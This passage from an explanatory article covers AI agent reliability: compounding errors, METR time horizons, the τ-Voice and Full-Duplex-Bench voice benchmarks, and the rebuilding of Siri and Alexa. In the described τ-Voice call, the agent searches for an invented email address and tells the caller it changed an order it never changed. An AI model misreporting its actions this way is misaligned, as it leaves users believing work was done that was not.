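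Much of this follows from τ-bench grading runs by the final state of the records. A run with an extra booking can hardly pass, while an extra lookup doesn't change the records. The result is still useful because customers also care about the records, not how many times an agent consulted them.

But the method misses some of the harm from reading errors, which can ruin a task, but usually only through a later action. If an agent misreads a date and books the wrong night, it has still made the right number of lookups and bookings, so the comparison shows nothing unusual.

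State-changing actions made up only 14% to 18% of the steps. In Joanne's twenty-step trip, that would be about three, for example booking the flights, booking the hotel and paying for a hire car. Suppose every step has a 0.95 chance of being right at first, and the assistant repairs 90% of its reading errors but none of the others. Its chance of completing the trip is

$$0.995^{17}\times0.95^3\approx0.79$$

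This is more than twice the 36% that follows from the simple argument. The three state-changing steps now account for nearly two thirds of the remaining risk.

### Why conversation survives the same arithmetic

A reply is also a long series of steps, since the model produces it one token at a time. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", that the risk of error compounds with each token. If each token had a 1% chance of spoiling the reply, only 37% of hundred-token replies would avoid being spoiled, and almost no thousand-token replies would.

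Models nevertheless write fluent replies of that length all the time. A sentence can continue well in many ways, so an unusual word seldom spoils it, and the model can choose later words to fit. For fluency, then, both $p$ and $r$ are very high.

As on the dental call, Joanne can also ask what a clumsy phrase means, and the phrase leaves no wrong record behind. But this protects her less from factual errors. If the assistant gives her the wrong departure time early in a long conversation, neither of them may notice, and everything they plan around it will be wrong too.

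### How long a task agents can finish

METR's main measure is the time horizon. The 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes an expert, that an agent is expected to have a 50% chance of completing. It measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people. METR counts only coherent pieces of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

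GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 as of March 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely, and in May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

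METR then added much longer tasks and published new results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

A 50% chance of success isn't enough for most errands. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which in its 2025 study was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 it was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of forty hours has an 80% horizon of roughly seven to ten hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

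These tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can usually check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's horizons with figures from inside AI companies. Its numbers imply that the 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own research work and about 9 minutes for Google's.

Task length alone can't explain such short horizons. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives more of the data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If failures accumulated at a constant rate, the 80% horizon should be close to an hour. The kind of work seems to matter a lot, since the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models.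 Some requests may also be impossible or too vague, and if more than a fifth of them were, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

Other tests of messy work also show that compounding errors are not the only problem. An agent can complete every step of such a task and still produce something that nobody wants to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees.

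Agents have still improved rapidly at paid work. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work matches or beats the human professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether compounding is a fixed barrier

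The formula $p^n$ is correct if its premises hold, but it doesn't imply that $p$ will stay the same. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, halving it doubles the horizon, so a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months means that agents' failure rate per hour of human work falls by about 90% in a year. Models also repair more of their own mistakes, and reasoning removed self-conditioning in the models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

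Because errors compound, an agent at any given time will be less dependable on longer tasks of the same kind, and can be very reliable only on much shorter ones. But compounding doesn't permanently limit how many steps agents can complete. Such a limit would make the jump on the Remote Labor Index hard to explain, though Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the human professional on more than half of the projects.

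For errands, the difficulty is now mostly in the few steps where errors are hard to repair. To complete Joanne's trip 99% of the time without any repairs, an assistant would need to get each of the twenty steps right 99.95% of the time. If it caught every reading error before acting on it, it would only need to get each of the three state-changing steps right 99.7% of the time.

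## Acting during a live spoken conversation

In a written task, nothing happens until the agent sends its next message, but on the telephone Joanne keeps talking. She coughs, says something to her daughter, changes her mind mid-sentence and expects a reply within a second or two. The receptionist has to get the same four tool calls right while all this is going on.

### What a live call adds

Names, codes and email addresses are easy to mishear because the surrounding words give few clues. An agent that misses a word in "the earliest appointment on Wednesday" can often guess it, but almost any letters could come before the 4471 in Joanne's member number. Every character also has to be right, so an agent that hears each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, gets a 20-character email address right only about 82% of the time.

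The agent also has to work out what each sound means. "Mm-hmm" means carry on, and "no, wait" means stop. Joanne may say "hold on a second" to her daughter rather than the agent. If she says "Tuesday, sorry, Wednesday", the agent has to replace Tuesday with Wednesday. Someone typing would have fixed the day before sending the message, but on a call the agent hears the mistake before the correction.

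Ray and colleagues published a three-minute simulated call in which nearly all of this happens. The caller, Mei Patel, has a synthetic Sichuan accent and is on a busy street. She wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, talks over her opening request and searches for an email address it invented. After she spells her name, it finds her account and asks which problem to deal with first. She says "Jigsaw first" and hears nothing for five seconds. When she says "Give me a moment" to someone else, the agent tells her to take her time.

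Later the agent offers Mei a 500-piece puzzle. She says "Yes, please", and it falls silent again without making the exchange. It corrects the address in her profile but not on her two orders, though it tells her it changed one of them. She thanks the agent and hangs up with one of her four changes made.

### The same tasks in writing and by telephone

That call comes from τ-Voice, a benchmark released in March 2026 by Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, and Princeton University. It has 278 tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telecoms company. It uses the same tools, company policies and grading of the final records as a written benchmark, so anyone can compare how voice and text agents score on the same tasks.

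GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, including the "um"s and restarts, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. The software then mixes in background noise and compresses the sound as a telephone line would. The two sides exchange audio in 200-millisecond slices, so either can talk over the other. Every two seconds a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt or murmur "mm-hmm". The software can pause the call between slices to give the model time to decide.

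In the clean audio, callers have American accents, stay quiet while the agent speaks and have no background noise. In the realistic audio, they have various accents and call from places with traffic, television or barking dogs. They also cough, interrupt and talk to other people, and the line sometimes cuts out for a fraction of a second. Ray and colleagues tested three audio-native systems released between December 2025 and February 2026. Each pair of figures gives the success rate on clean audio, then on realistic audio.

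| | Shop | Airline | Telecoms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in writing | 81% | 83% | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1, in writing | 76% | 53% | 34% | 54% |
| xAI's Grok, by voice | 48%, 39% | 46%, 36% | 58%, 40% | 51%, 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, by voice | 71%, 45% | 48%, 40% | 28%, 21% | 49%, 35% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, by voice | 45%, 30% | 28%, 30% | 20%, 18% | 31%, 26% |

Even the best voice agent completed less than half as many tasks on realistic audio as GPT-5 did in writing. Most of that gap was already present on clean audio, where the voice agents' completion rates were 34 to 54 percentage points lower than GPT-5's in writing. Noise, accents and interruptions lowered them by another 5 to 14 points.

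The systems also handled conversation differently. On realistic audio, OpenAI's model answered every time the caller finished speaking and always stopped when the caller interrupted. But it also stopped for nearly every "mm-hmm", and it ignored remarks to other people only 10% of the time. Grok kept talking through 93% of the "mm-hmm"s, but also through a quarter of the real interruptions. Google's model was best at ignoring remarks to other people, doing so 45% of the time, but it failed to answer about a fifth of the caller's turns.

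### Accents, noise and interruptions

Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the shop's clean calls to find out which ones lower performance under realistic conditions. "Noise" here includes muffled and missing audio, and "turn-taking" covers interruptions, murmurs, coughs and remarks to other people.

| Shop tasks | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
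| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but the effect varied by model. Grok lost 18 points, while Google's model lost only one. If that difference holds for real callers, someone with a strong accent could get far worse service from one company's assistant than from another's.

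Some of Grok's loss may be due to chance, though. The realistic calls had the same kinds of accents plus noise and interruptions, which seem unlikely to help, yet Grok scored nine points higher on them than on the calls with accents alone. Each score covers only 114 tasks, so a difference of a few points means little. Ray and colleagues ran the clean and realistic conditions a second time and found a statistically significant drop for all three systems. The evidence that realistic calls are harder is therefore stronger than the evidence about which feature of those calls matters most.

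The accents are also synthetic. A speech generator produces each voice from a written description that covers more than accent. In the versions that Artificial Analysis adapted for its tests, the man from Dhaka speaks slowly and sounds far away, while the woman from Sichuan speaks fast. A system may therefore fail with these callers because of distance or speed rather than accent. Ray and colleagues call their accent results indicative, not definitive.

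### Why the calls failed

Ray and colleagues then studied 91 failed calls. Some came from tasks that text models had completed but most voice agents had failed on clean audio. The rest came from tasks that most voice agents had completed on clean audio but failed on realistic audio. Two people labelled the first critical error in each call. They agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the others by discussion.

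They blamed the simulated caller for 14 failures and the agent for 77:

| The agent's first critical error | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 13 | 16 |
| Mishearing | 10 | 16 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 6 |
| Running out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Failing to notice speech, or going silent | 1 | 4 |

The main bottleneck was authentication, or checking who the caller is. The shop's agent can't do anything until it has found the customer's account, using either an email address or a name and postcode. The agents were instructed to ask callers to spell these out, but often got them wrong even then. Sierra's *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice* points out that when this step fails, everything after it fails too. A text agent avoids the problem because it can copy an email address exactly as the customer typed it.

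Artificial Analysis now tests this skill separately. In its τ-Entity benchmark, an agent calls a customer of a clinic, garage or hotel to collect one missing detail, such as a surname or a medication. The agent passes only if it records the detail correctly on an ordinary line, on a noisy line, and when the customer's speech is heavily distorted.

However, perfect hearing would have prevented only about a third of the agents' failures. Logical errors were slightly more common overall, and they happened even when the agent heard every word correctly. Agents cancelled the wrong item, filled in a tool's arguments incorrectly, or completed only half of a request. Logical errors probably make up a larger share of all failed calls than the sample shows, because it left out tasks that were also too hard for the text models.

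In the conference talk *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, Ray attributed 94.8% of failures to poor general conversational skills and the rest to a lack of knowledge specific to one industry. If so, the same improvements would help voice agents at a shop, an airline and a dental clinic.

### Little time to think

A text agent can reason for a minute before it answers, but a caller who hears a minute of silence will probably hang up. The simulated callers in τ-Voice ask whether anyone is still there and give up if they get no reply after asking twice. Developers have therefore built voice models to respond quickly, which leaves little time for reasoning.

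GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI released in May 2026, lets developers choose among five levels of reasoning effort, from minimal to extra high. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives results for two of them. At minimal effort, the model answered 71.8% of spoken reasoning questions correctly and began to speak after 1.12 seconds. At high effort, it began after 2.33 seconds and got 96.6% right, making about an eighth as many mistakes. Reasoning helped less with τ-Voice's customer-service tasks, where the score rose from 30.8% to 39.8%.

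The delay has since shrunk. In early December, Artificial Analysis listed a delay of 1.14 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort, almost the same as at minimal effort. Grok Voice 3.0, which gets nearly all of the questions right, began to speak after 0.81 seconds. Some systems still need much longer to answer accurately. StepAudio 3 Realtime got 99.7% right but took 8.83 seconds to start speaking.

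Reasoning also produced the largest single improvement on τ-Voice. Ray and colleagues report that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 (OpenAI's first GPT-Realtime) to 67% in April 2026 (xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0). Of that 37-point gain, 29 points came in about two months, when xAI added explicit reasoning to its voice model. The best text models scored about 85% at the time, so the best voice score had risen from less than half of the text score to nearly four fifths of it.

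But the size of the last jump is uncertain. When Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark itself, it got 52.1% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, 15 points lower than Sierra's result. Their scores for OpenAI's August 2025 model were close, at 30% and 30.4%.

Artificial Analysis has since moved to τ-Voice 2.0. This version has 50 tasks for each of the three businesses, and GPT-5.5 plays the caller, with only two voices. Its leaderboard in early December included these systems. Artificial Analysis measured the delay on the reasoning questions, not on the customer-service calls.

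| System | τ-Voice score | Delay before first sound |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 82.8% | 0.80 s |
| Gemini 4 Live (High) | 75.0% | 0.39 s |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 74.5% | 1.34 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 0.81 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 68.6% | 1.35 s |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 59.3% | 1.24 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 1.18 s |

Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions of the tasks aren't comparable, so Phonic's 82.8% can't be measured against the 85% that text models reached on the original version. The leaderboard can't serve as a single ranking either, because older systems still have their version 1.0 scores. To know whether voice models have caught up with text models, we'd need text scores on version 2.0.

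Comparing the two settings of Gemini 3.8 Live is safer, provided both scores come from version 2.0. Extended thinking more than doubled the score on these long calls, but it lowered task success on the Speech Agent Arena's short errands from 94.6% to 86.0%. A dental clinic that only takes simple bookings might do better without extended thinking.

### Filling the silence

An agent can talk to cover the wait while a tool runs. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes two features of GPT-Realtime-2 that do this. Developers can have the model say "let me check that" before an answer, and the model can announce a tool call with a phrase like "checking your calendar". These phrases reassure the caller, but they don't prove that a tool is running.

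*One Model Talks Another One Thinks* describes how GPT-Live's voice model decides many times a second whether to talk, listen, wait, interrupt, murmur or trigger a tool, and leaves harder work to a second model. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a similar split, in which a front end says "Let me pull that up" before a back end makes the tool call. The front end keeps listening while it speaks, so the back end usually receives the caller's whole request.

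Filler can make a slow agent seem fast. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, using 100 recordings of requests by twelve English speakers, some with Korean or Russian backgrounds. The speakers mostly used everyday microphones and had no fixed script, so the recordings contain natural pauses, false starts and corrections. The agents had to make one or more tool calls with exactly the right details.

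Ultravox, a voice model with open weights, used filler in 88% of its responses. It said its first word after an average of 3.9 seconds, compared with 6.4 for GPT-Realtime. But it was about two seconds slower than GPT-Realtime to make its first tool call, and a second and a half slower to give the actual answer. It also talked over the speaker in nearly half of the recordings.

| System | Tasks completed | Completed when the speaker made a correction | Tool call before the speaker had finished | Time to the answer | No spoken reply |
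|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% | 11% | 6.9 s | 4% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 17% | 4.3 s | 22% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 18% | 7.3 s | 8% |
| Cascaded system | 45% | 18% | not given | 10.1 s | 0% |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 42% | 6.7 s | 6% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% | 23% | 8.4 s | 4% |

Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest but often didn't answer. It still made tool calls in 19 of the 22 recordings where it said nothing. This is the reverse of claiming to have booked an appointment without doing so. A caller who hears nothing may repeat the request and end up with two bookings.

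### Changing a request in mid-sentence

An agent can save time by making a tool call before the speaker has finished, but the speaker may still change the request. In one of the recordings, the speaker asks for a flight to Rome on June 1, then changes this to Milan on June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 began searching for Rome more than two seconds before the speaker finished. The cascaded system also searched for Rome. Lin and colleagues think its speech recogniser had finalised the transcript before the correction came. GPT-Realtime waited, and was the only system to get everything right.

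Gemini could still have searched again for Milan, but it didn't. Booking the flight early would have been much worse. A developer could safely get most of the speed by letting an agent run lookups while the caller is talking but delaying state-changing actions until the caller has finished.

The results for corrections are rough. They are consistent with a set of only 17 recordings, which would put GPT-Realtime just two recordings ahead of Gemini Live 2.5. All the systems did worse on harder tasks. GPT-Realtime completed 75% of the tasks that needed one tool call but only 43% of the hardest ones, which needed several calls and had conflicting requirements.

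People also change their minds after the agent has started work. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests this with a simulated user who asks how a task is going, changes its priority, adds another task or withdraws a request while the tools are still running. The user also interrupts while the agent is reading out the results, which tests whether the agent can resume where it stopped. Its tools take time to run, whereas those in τ-Voice and Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 return their results at once.

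### Speech, speed or a weaker model

Speech may not explain the whole gap between GPT-5's 85% and the voice agents' scores. Besides listening instead of reading, the voice agents have to answer quickly and run on different models.

Laskar and colleagues changed only the first of these. They took written requests from existing tests of tool calls and had a speech synthesiser read them aloud, keeping the tools and correct answers the same. They used male and female voices and added noise from places like cafés, buses and kitchens at four levels. On the 313 requests from Confetti, switching from text to speech lowered scores by only 1.8 points for Qwen3-Omni, the smallest gap they report, and 4.8 for GPT-Realtime-1.5, the largest. When a model succeeded with text but failed with speech, it had usually made the right kind of call with a wrong value in it, as a receptionist might after mishearing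 a member number.

Such losses compound over a conversation. If speech caused 4.8% of tool calls to fail and nobody repaired any, 39% of ten-call tasks that would otherwise have succeeded would fail. Real callers can repeat themselves, so the loss should be smaller. But nobody interrupts or corrects a request in Laskar and colleagues' recordings, and doing so in a real conversation could make the loss larger.

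GPT-4.1's written scores in τ-Voice help separate the other two causes. On clean audio, GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored five or six points below GPT-4.1 in each of the three businesses. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, scored 31 points below GPT-5, although both worked in writing. If GPT-4.1 is about as capable as the model inside GPT-Realtime-1.5, then about 31 of the 36 points between GPT-5 and OpenAI's voice agent are unrelated to speech. That assumption is very uncertain, because τ-Voice doesn't test the two on equal terms. The results include no such counterpart for Google's or xAI's models.

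The results on telecoms tasks support the same conclusion. Grok completed 40% of them over a noisy line, while GPT-4.1 completed only 34% in writing. More recent evidence comes from GPT-Live-1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* explains that developers can choose which text model does its reasoning. GPT-Live-1 scored 74.5% on τ-Voice 2.0 with GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, and 59.3% with Sol at low effort. The voice model was the same in both cases, so the 15-point difference came from the text model and how much it reasoned.

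The effect of the time limit is harder to isolate. τ-Voice's simulated callers are more patient than real ones, and only five of the 91 failed calls ran out of time. The limit probably matters more when a company designs a voice model, since a model that must answer within a second can't be as large or reason as long as one that can take a minute. The time limit would then be partly why the voice model is weaker. The limit seems to be loosening quickly, since several of the newest systems score well and still start speaking in under a second. But that first sound may be filler, so it doesn't show how long a caller waits for the answer.

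A cascaded system would make a cleaner test. Researchers could give a text model the tasks in writing, then repeat them with speech recognition in front of the same model. The τ-Voice software supports this, but Ray and colleagues hadn't published such a comparison when they reported the 67% score. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 includes a cascaded system, built on GPT-4o, which completed 45% of tasks compared with 60% for GPT-Realtime-1.5. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to transcription errors because they regard the two systems as sharing an underlying language model. GPT-Realtime-1.5 is much newer than GPT-4o, though, so better training could account for some of the difference.

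Both benchmarks use only English, and mishearing may cause more failures in languages with less training data. Neither benchmark tests human agents on the same poor phone lines. A person would mishear some email addresses too, so without that comparison we can't tell how many of the failed calls a good receptionist would have handled correctly.

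## Siri and Alexa: assistants that could talk before they could act

τ-Voice gives an agent every tool its tasks require, and the tools answer at once. An assistant on a phone or a kitchen speaker has to work with apps, lamps and websites that other companies built. If Joanne asks hers to book a check-up, it may fail because the model chose the wrong action, because the clinic's app offers no action for booking, or because the clinic's server is slow or down. Each time she ends up without an appointment, and she may not be able to tell why.

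Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa have probably failed in all three ways. Both were already widely used when the companies tried to rebuild them around large language models, and both companies demonstrated the new versions long before they were ready.

### Siri's two-year delay

In June 2024 Apple announced a Siri that would search a user's messages and email and carry out actions across apps. For example, a user could ask for the podcast a friend had sent, and Siri would find it and perhaps play it. Apple released other AI features that autumn, but in March 2025 it postponed these Siri features.

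Apple delayed new Siri features that worked as intended only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Tom's Guide's *Siri 2.0 features reportedly only working ‘two-thirds to 80% of the time’*. At an internal meeting about the delay, senior director Robby Walker told staff that the features weren't quite ready for the public, although competitors might have launched them "in this state or worse".

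If every request had the same chance of success, someone who made five a day would have no failures on 13% to 33% of days. We can't compare the underlying success rate with a benchmark score because it comes without a list of the requests or a definition of "as intended".

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, blamed the design, as Ulanoff reported in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (2025). Apple had a first version working around the time of the announcement and expected to release it by December, or by spring at the latest. Engineers then spent months making it search better and handle more app actions, but it never became good enough, so they moved to a second design they had already begun. Federighi described the first design as roughly half of the second, which extends the same approach to all of Siri.

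A shortage of app actions probably wasn't the main problem at this stage. The features relied heavily on Apple's own apps, such as Messages and Mail, and Apple can add actions to those itself.

The rebuilt assistant uses Google's Gemini models, according to Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* (2026). Apple (2026) introduced it as Siri AI on June 8 and released it, still in beta, with iOS 27 in September. According to Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?*, Apple had by then settled a class-action lawsuit over marketing features that never arrived. Apple's ambitions for the new assistant were modest. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* describes it as focused more on gathering information, and quotes Federighi saying that it was "very early days" for agents that carry out long tasks.

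### The actions an app declares

Siri acts in an app through App Intents, which are actions that a developer declares in the app's code so that other software on the phone can use them. A dental clinic's app might declare one called "book appointment", with a date, a time and a patient's name as its arguments, and include the code that makes the booking. The declaration does the same job as the tool descriptions in the receptionist's scaffold. The app may have a booking button on its screen, but Siri can't use it without a matching intent.

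At its release, Siri AI could use only some of these intents. MacStories' *Posts tagged with "Siri AI"* explains that freely worded requests worked only in domains for which Apple had written fixed schemas, such as calendars, reminders and messages. A developer whose app fitted none of these domains could offer an App Shortcut, a set phrase that includes the app's name. Siri has no action to call in an app that supports neither, however well the model understands the request.

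Health data is a likely example. *The Siri AI data sources testing and discovery thread* lists requests that people tried on the beta version. One person asked when their last workout was, and Siri replied "Nothing found in Calendar". In Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), Jason Snell also names Health as an app that Siri needs to connect to. Without a suitable action, Siri seems to have used the nearest one it had, much as the dental receptionist might "move" an appointment by booking a second one. A missing action can therefore look like a bad choice by the model. It would have been better for Siri to say that it couldn't see any workouts.

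Apple is now removing the restriction. About two months after the September release, it gave developers a test version, iOS 27.3, in which they can mark any App Intent as a tool. Siri can then use that tool however the user words the request. Each app can offer up to 40 tools. It can also offer "skills", which are written instructions for longer jobs that can chain up to 32 tool calls. MacStories expects iOS 27.3 to be released in January 2027, but apps with tools and skills can't reach the App Store until the spring.

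This should make missing actions less common but may lead to more wrong choices. Someone with twenty such apps could have as many as 800 tools on one phone, and similar apps will offer similar tools. The long chains are also fragile, since a chain of 32 calls that each succeed 99% of the time would succeed only 72% of the time without repairs. Apple told developers that the fixed schemas are still their best option because it has already done the work to make sure they function.

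Access to apps can matter more than the quality of the model. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) considers Siri AI's models inferior to its competitors' and wouldn't use Siri AI instead of ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple question. But Siri is built into the phone, can draw on the owner's personal data, and can act in the apps the owner already uses. Viticci argues that no other company can match that combination.

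### 125 requests and a garage door

The week Siri AI came out, the technology journalist David Pogue tried 125 requests on it, from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?" In the follow-up post, *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, Pogue (2026) sums up the result as "*so* much better than you think". Six Colors agrees that Siri AI works well and says the list includes some surprising successes and a few failures.

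The follow-up is a log of one busy day. Between dinner on Wednesday and dinner on Thursday, Pogue made 14 requests, and 12 of them only asked Siri to look something up or work something out. Two of those 12 went wrong. Siri couldn't find a photo of Pogue with Tim Cook, and it recommended a food vending machine that was inside a locked government building. The other two requests were actions, correcting a word in a message and sending a photo to Pogue's wife, and both worked. Pogue chose the day to show Siri's potential, so a typical day might go less well. The log is encouraging about Siri's ability to find things, but two actions are far too few to show how dependably it acts.

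Other users have found the new Siri less dependable at everyday actions. In *Siri Successes and Failures* (2026), the podcaster podfeet describes using Siri on a watch to open a garage door. The old Siri started the door within a few seconds. The new one often misses the command unless podfeet holds the watch's button for a full second after speaking, and then takes another five to ten seconds to pass it on. The door and the home system are presumably the same, so the extra delay most likely comes from the new Siri, though a user can't tell whether speech recognition, the model or a server is responsible. In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) calls the new Siri really capable but reports waiting several seconds just to pause audio.

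podfeet also asks Siri to send messages through the app Telegram. This usually works, but lately Siri has sometimes replied that it can't send a Telegram. Since it does so on other days, the app must offer the action. That leaves a wrong choice by the model or a temporary fault. podfeet wonders whether Siri is thinking of a Western Union telegram, which would be a wrong choice, but a brief failure to reach the app could produce the same reply.

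The same reasoning helps with other complaints. *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026) reports problems from regular use, and *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) collects complaints from Reddit. Both articles appeared in November. The table also includes two reports from the summer's beta versions, one from the Apple developer forum post *Siri AI broken*.

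| What happened | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Siri ticked items off a grocery list, then repeatedly read out the same incomplete list of what remained (Stinson) | Siri could reach the list, and the fault wasn't random | Whether the app returned only part of the list or the model left items out |
| Siri didn't turn on the lights (Stinson) | Very little | Any of the three causes, or a fault in the lamp |
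| Siri showed that it was active, then went silent after the request (Persaud) | The phone had started Siri | Whether it missed the words or failed later |
| Siri opened the crop tool and told the user to rotate the photo himself (Gizmodo) | Apple lists rotating a photo among Siri's actions, so one should exist | Whether the model overlooked it or the action didn't work yet |
| Siri answered "Uh oh, something went wrong" when asked for the next Friday the 13th (*Siri AI broken*) | The question needs no other app, so a fault in Siri's own service is likely | Which part of the service failed |

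None of these reports gives a failure rate. Nobody has counted how many requests worked, and people are more likely to post when their lights fail to turn on. The reports do show that some of the failures involve very simple commands, which the old Siri could often carry out.

Apple lets owners switch back to Siri Classic, so they can test some of this themselves. If the old version turns on a lamp twenty times out of twenty and the new one only fifteen, the lamp probably isn't causing the failures. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions may control the lamp differently.

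### Putting a language model into Alexa

Alexa, by contrast, already worked with thousands of outside devices and services before Amazon tried to add a language model. Goldman (2024) interviewed more than a dozen former employees about that attempt for *How Amazon blew Alexa’s shot to dominate AI*. The original Alexa used a collection of small machine-learning models and thousands of handwritten rules to turn a command such as "turn on the lights" into an action. Amazon demonstrated a much more conversational version in September 2023, but it didn't meet the company's criteria for release.

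The employees described several technical obstacles. Amazon had huge numbers of recorded requests, but customers had learned to speak to Alexa in short commands, so the recordings contained little natural conversation and the team had to generate artificial dialogues. The models were also unreliable at calling outside software, and each additional device added another way for a call to fail. A former manager who had worked on Alexa's smart-home features said that even OpenAI's GPT-4o had difficulty with such calls, which fits its modest scores on τ-bench at the time.

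The company's structure made things worse because separate divisions, such as home, music and shopping, each wanted to fine-tune the shared model on their own data. When the music team trained it to handle requests like playing Rihanna, then Tupac, then pausing for half an hour, it could become worse at controlling lights and thermostats. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which later training damages what a model learned earlier. A scientist who worked on the home features called finding a balance among twelve divisions "almost a lottery".

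Amazon told Goldman that the former employees' information was out of date and denied that it had made Alexa a low priority. The sources were anonymous, and some had left in frustration, but Amazon engineers later described some of the same difficulties in public.

ZenML's *Transforming a Voice Assistant from Scripted Commands to Generative AI Conversation* (2025) summarises a talk by members of the Alexa team about the finished product, Alexa+. It divides Alexa's abilities among "experts", each of which handles one kind of task. Suppose a customer says, "Let me know if Daisy is not fed by noon every day." (Daisy is a dog.) The system works through these steps:

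1. A language model chooses an expert, which could be the one for notifications, reminders or calendars.
2. It chooses among the functions that this expert offers.
3. It fills in the arguments, such as the time, the condition and who should receive the message.
4. The expert's software carries out the call.

The team considers the choice of expert the hardest and most important step, because later steps can hardly make up for a wrong choice. Dividing the functions among experts leaves fewer options in each decision. With 20 experts that have 15 functions each (illustrative numbers), the model chooses from 20 options and then from 15, instead of from 300 at once. But if it gets each choice right 98% of the time, it gets both right only 96% of the time. The division therefore improves accuracy only if a single choice from all 300 would be right less than 96% of the time.

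The model also needs information about the home, but too much does harm. A list of the household's lamps helped with "turn on the lights" but made Alexa worse at "play some music". The conflict between home and music, which had earlier appeared in training, now appeared in the text the model reads. Engineers had also added an example to the instructions whenever they fixed a bug. Accuracy eventually fell, partly because some examples contradicted others, and the engineers had to remove many of them.

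### One or two seconds to turn on a light

The Alexa team wanted the assistant to respond within a second or two. People will wait for a chatbot's answer to appear word by word, but users of the old Alexa were used to a light coming on almost as soon as they asked. Models are more accurate when they write out their reasoning, as was also the case in the voice benchmarks, but the team turned this off for customers because it took too long.

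Alexa+ does as much as possible in advance. It starts fetching the list of devices when it hears the word "Alexa", and it can begin choosing an expert before the user has finished speaking. Running the model fewer times per request saved the most time. If each run takes half a second, finding a lamp, checking it and switching it on in three separate runs takes a second and a half. Engineers can combine the three functions into one that needs a single run.

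Alexa+ can also guess. In speculative execution, a small, fast model and a large, more accurate one choose an expert at the same time. The software starts work on the small model's choice and throws that work away if the large model disagrees. Let the small model take $t_s$ seconds, the large one $t_l$, and the expert's own work $t_e$. If the models agree with chance $q$, the average wait is

$$T=q\max(t_l,\,t_s+t_e)+(1-q)(t_l+t_e)$$

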